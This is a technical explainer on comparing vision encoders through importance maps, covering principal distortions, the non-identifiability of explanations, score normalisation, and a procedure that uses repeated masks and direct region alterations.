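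By the usual measure, that second search succeeds completely. Kidneys often appear in the same slices as the liver and have a similar density, so an encoder can find liver slices by detecting kidneys. Relying on the kidneys instead of the liver would matter for a patient who has lost a kidney, or for a doctor who wants to find livers with similar tumours. But the maps come from different queries, so they don't show what two encoders do with the same slice. The researchers also didn't hide the kidneys to check whether the system would then return different slices.

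### Searching for changes that separate encoders

The hospital example suggests an alternative, searching directly for images on which two encoders disagree. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2025) does this for very small changes to an image.

A small change $\epsilon$ in an image moves its embedding by about $J\epsilon$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel. An encoder's sensitivity to the change is the length of that movement:

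$$d(\epsilon) = \|J\epsilon\|$$

For a given image and set of encoders, Feather and colleagues search for two changes, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, for which the quantity

$$\log \frac{d(\epsilon_1)}{d(\epsilon_2)}$$

varies as much as possible between encoders. Suppose $\epsilon_1$ moves one encoder's embedding by 2 and $\epsilon_2$ moves it by 0.5, while the other encoder has the opposite sensitivities. The log ratios are then 1.39 and −1.39. Multiplying all of an encoder's embeddings by 10 would leave its ratio unchanged, so encoders with very different scales can still be compared.

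The method was applied to several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast areas, which often belong to the main object, while ResNet-50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas, such as a patch of even colour. The same difference appeared in three separately trained copies of each network, so it wasn't an accident of one training run.

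They then added networks trained on images with altered textures, which is meant to make networks rely more on shape. The two changes still separated AlexNet from ResNet-50, regardless of training. When they instead added networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, the changes separated these from the ordinary networks, regardless of architecture. Whether training matters more than architecture can therefore depend on the kind of training.

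Many networks score equally well on measures of overall similarity to brain responses, which motivated Feather and colleagues' work. Their main experiments don't establish that the AlexNet and ResNet-50 they tested had similar embeddings overall, so the results show that the networks' sensitivities differ, but not that they differ despite a high CKA. The method also applies only to tiny changes. A network might respond strongly to faint noise in a smooth sky and still produce nearly the same embedding when the whole sky is hidden. RELAX would then give the sky a low score.

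### Good predictions, different maps

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied whether networks that predict people's judgments also agree about which image regions matter. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that people had rated for how authentic they looked. They trained a small network on top of each of six frozen networks to predict the ratings, repeating this ten times with different starting weights and data splits.

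People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by estimating only quality. The third column of the table therefore gives the correlation that remains after removing the effect of quality. The last column shows how well the Grad-CAM maps from the ten repetitions agree.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | After removing quality | Agreement between repetitions |
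|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

VGG19 predicts authenticity slightly better than EfficientNetB3, but nearly all of its success comes from information about quality. This is evidence that the two encoders reach similar accuracy using different information, and it doesn't depend on any importance map.

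The maps also differed between networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps for each image and network before comparing networks, which removes much of the variation between repetitions. Grad-CAM maps from different networks still agreed much less than repeated maps from the same network did. With a method that hides small squares, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35. LIME also gave low correlations.

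This is good evidence that predictions don't determine maps, but weaker evidence about the encoders. The maps explain a predicted rating, so they depend on the small network as well as the frozen one. The repetitions changed only the small network, so an agreement of 0.99 doesn't show that a fully retrained VGG19 would produce the same map. The near-zero correlations also lack a reference point, because the square-hiding method was too slow to repeat for every version of each network. Some of its squares were only 3 pixels wide, and maps made by hiding such small squares may be erratic even for networks that use the same regions.

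Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single network in that experiment. Part of this gain may come from cancelling random errors, but we would also expect a gain if the networks used partly different information.

### Why raw similarities can't be compared

Comparing two encoders by their RELAX scores for the same region fails if one encoder gives a high similarity to almost any pair of images. For example, adding a third number that is always 10 to the output of the extractor (2A, B) adds no information about the image, but it makes all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

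| Region | (2A, B), divided score | (2A, B, 10), divided score | (2A, B), minus mean | (2A, B, 10), minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.362 | 0.0096 |
| B | 0.724 | 0.990 | 0.138 | 0.0024 |
| C | 0.585 | 0.988 | 0 | 0 |

In the second encoder, the ignored region C has a divided score of 0.988, which is higher than the first encoder's score for its most important region. Subtracting the mean similarity fixes this, but the scores still can't be compared directly, because the second encoder seems to depend on A far less than the first even though it contains the same information about A. The two encoders have a CKA of 1, because centring removes the constant number. Both encoders rank the regions in the same order, so ranks are safer to compare than scores.

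The average similarity between unrelated photographs gives a rough scale for comparing drops in similarity across encoders. If that average is 0.95 for one encoder, a drop of 0.02 is 40% of the distance from an identical image to an unrelated one, but only 2.5% for an encoder whose average is 0.2.

Encoders also differ in how they respond to hidden regions in general. Alharthi and colleagues altered increasing portions of each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and used CKA to measure how much the embeddings changed. With 70% of the image masked, the change was 0.76 for the self-supervised method BYOL, 0.44 for their own method INSPIRE and 0.33 for MAE. BYOL and INSPIRE have similar accuracies with a linear classifier (62.5% and 65.4%), which wouldn't have predicted the gap between them. MAE was trained on many incomplete images, which may explain why masking changes its embeddings so little.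 The smaller change doesn't mean that MAE ignores the objects in the picture.

### When different maps mean little

Most differences between maps may not be worth explaining, if only because the maps are noisy. If two maps of the same image from the same encoder have a correlation of only 0.7, we can't expect maps from different encoders to have a correlation of 0.9.

The masks can also create differences, because the same fill can disturb one encoder more than another. Given the results of Roberts and colleagues, black or average-colour fills would be safer than random pixels or heavy blur for comparing SigLIP and DINOv3.

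A deeper objection is that the two hospital encoders have different maps because masks separate two redundant codes, which never differ in practice. On ordinary scans, the encoders hold the same information and are interchangeable. If the hospital keeps its software and uses only its own scans, it has no practical reason to care which corner an encoder reads. The corner matters if another hospital plans to use the encoder, or if a software update might remove one of the codes.

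Encoders can use the same regions and still have different maps, as (2A, B) and (A, 2B) do. Whether they count as equivalent depends on the task. The difference needn't matter to a linear classifier, but it does matter for image search, where cosine similarity gives more weight to A in the first and to B in the second.

Two encoders can produce matching maps even if they record different information. For example, if one records the colour of a bird and the other records its shape, both maps may highlight the same bird.

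### A fairer comparison

The following procedure separates real differences from most of these artefacts:

1. Choose several hundred images before looking at any maps, and crop and resize them identically for both encoders.
2. Draw two sets of 3,000 masks, and use both sets with both encoders.
3. Compute the divided scores, subtract each map's mean similarity, and average the result over the cells of a 7 by 7 grid.
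4. For each image, calculate the rank correlation between the two maps from the same encoder.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between maps from different encoders, always pairing maps from different mask sets.
6. Find regions on which the encoders disagree in many images, and alter those regions directly.

Each encoder expects colours on its own scale, so identical pixels can become different inputs. Masks should therefore be applied before the colours are converted. Otherwise, setting hidden pixels to zero after conversion may give them a slightly different colour for each encoder. This is easy to overlook when comparing encoders such as DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which come from different projects with different software.

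Two maps made with the same masks share some of their sampling errors, which can make them look more alike than they are. Pairing maps from different mask sets avoids this. Subtracting the mean similarity shows whether a region scores above or below the background, and it doesn't change the ranks within a map.

The correlations between repeated maps give a ceiling for the correlation between encoders. If repeated maps correlate at 0.90 for one encoder and 0.80 for the other, even encoders with the same true map would reach only about

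$$\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.80} = 0.85$$

A correlation of 0.60 between the encoders would then be evidence of a difference, but 0.83 would not. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations with independent errors and approximate for ranks. Re Depaolini and Hasson use the same reasoning for predicted ratings. From reliabilities of 0.67 for people and 0.91 for Barlow Twins, they estimate that the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.78.

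Two maps may correlate at 0.4 only because both have high values in the centre, so we also need a lower reference point. We can estimate the agreement expected from position alone by correlating one encoder's map of each image with the other encoder's map of a different image.

The procedure requires 1,200 maps for 300 images, which would take about 41 minutes on one graphics card at the speed Møller and colleagues measured for RELAX. These maps are enough to compare two particular networks, but comparing SwAV and SimCLR as training methods would also require several networks trained with each.

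### Altering the disputed region

The last step tests a map's prediction of what will happen if someone changes a region. For the hospital scans, hiding the top-left code lowers the first encoder's similarity from 1 to 0.447 and leaves the second encoder's at 1. Hiding the bottom-right code does the reverse. These results confirm that the encoders rely on different corners.

Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) make similar measurements in *CI-JEPA*. They start from I-JEPA, a self-supervised method in which a network predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. They also train the network to predict how an embedding will change after a specified alteration. For photographs of flowers, they covered the centre of the flower, tinted the background or blurred the background, and measured how far the embedding moved:

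| Alteration | Average movement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the flower's centre | 4.42 | 0.37 |
| Tinting the background | 3.48 | 0.98 |
| Blurring the background | 2.83 | 0.74 |

Covering the centre had 1.27 times the effect of the tint and 1.56 times the effect of the blur. These ratios are easier to compare between encoders than the distances themselves, because the ratios stay the same if all of an encoder's embeddings are multiplied by a constant. But the ratios depend on the strength of each alteration, and a stronger tint might have moved the embedding further than covering the centre did. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and size of their alterations may have contributed to the order of the effects.

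These movements were measured only for CI-JEPA, so the results can't be used to compare encoders. A comparison would have been useful because the two baselines, I-JEPA and an ordinary pretrained vision transformer, had the same accuracy of 77.55%. The same alterations could have shown whether these two networks differ in how much they rely on the flower and the background. CI-JEPA's accuracy was 78.14%, or six more correct answers than either baseline on the 1,020 validation images.

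The two birds in the RELAX example would make a good test of this kind. One could replace the farther bird with matching background, separately alter an equally large patch of background, and compare the two effects within each encoder. If SwAV uses the farther bird and SimCLR doesn't, replacing the bird should change SwAV's embedding clearly more than altering the patch does, but change SimCLR's about as much. Repeating the test with the nearer bird removed would check whether the two birds are redundant. If replacing the farther bird then has a strong effect on SimCLR's embedding, SimCLR can use that bird, and the bird scored low in the map because the nearer one was present.
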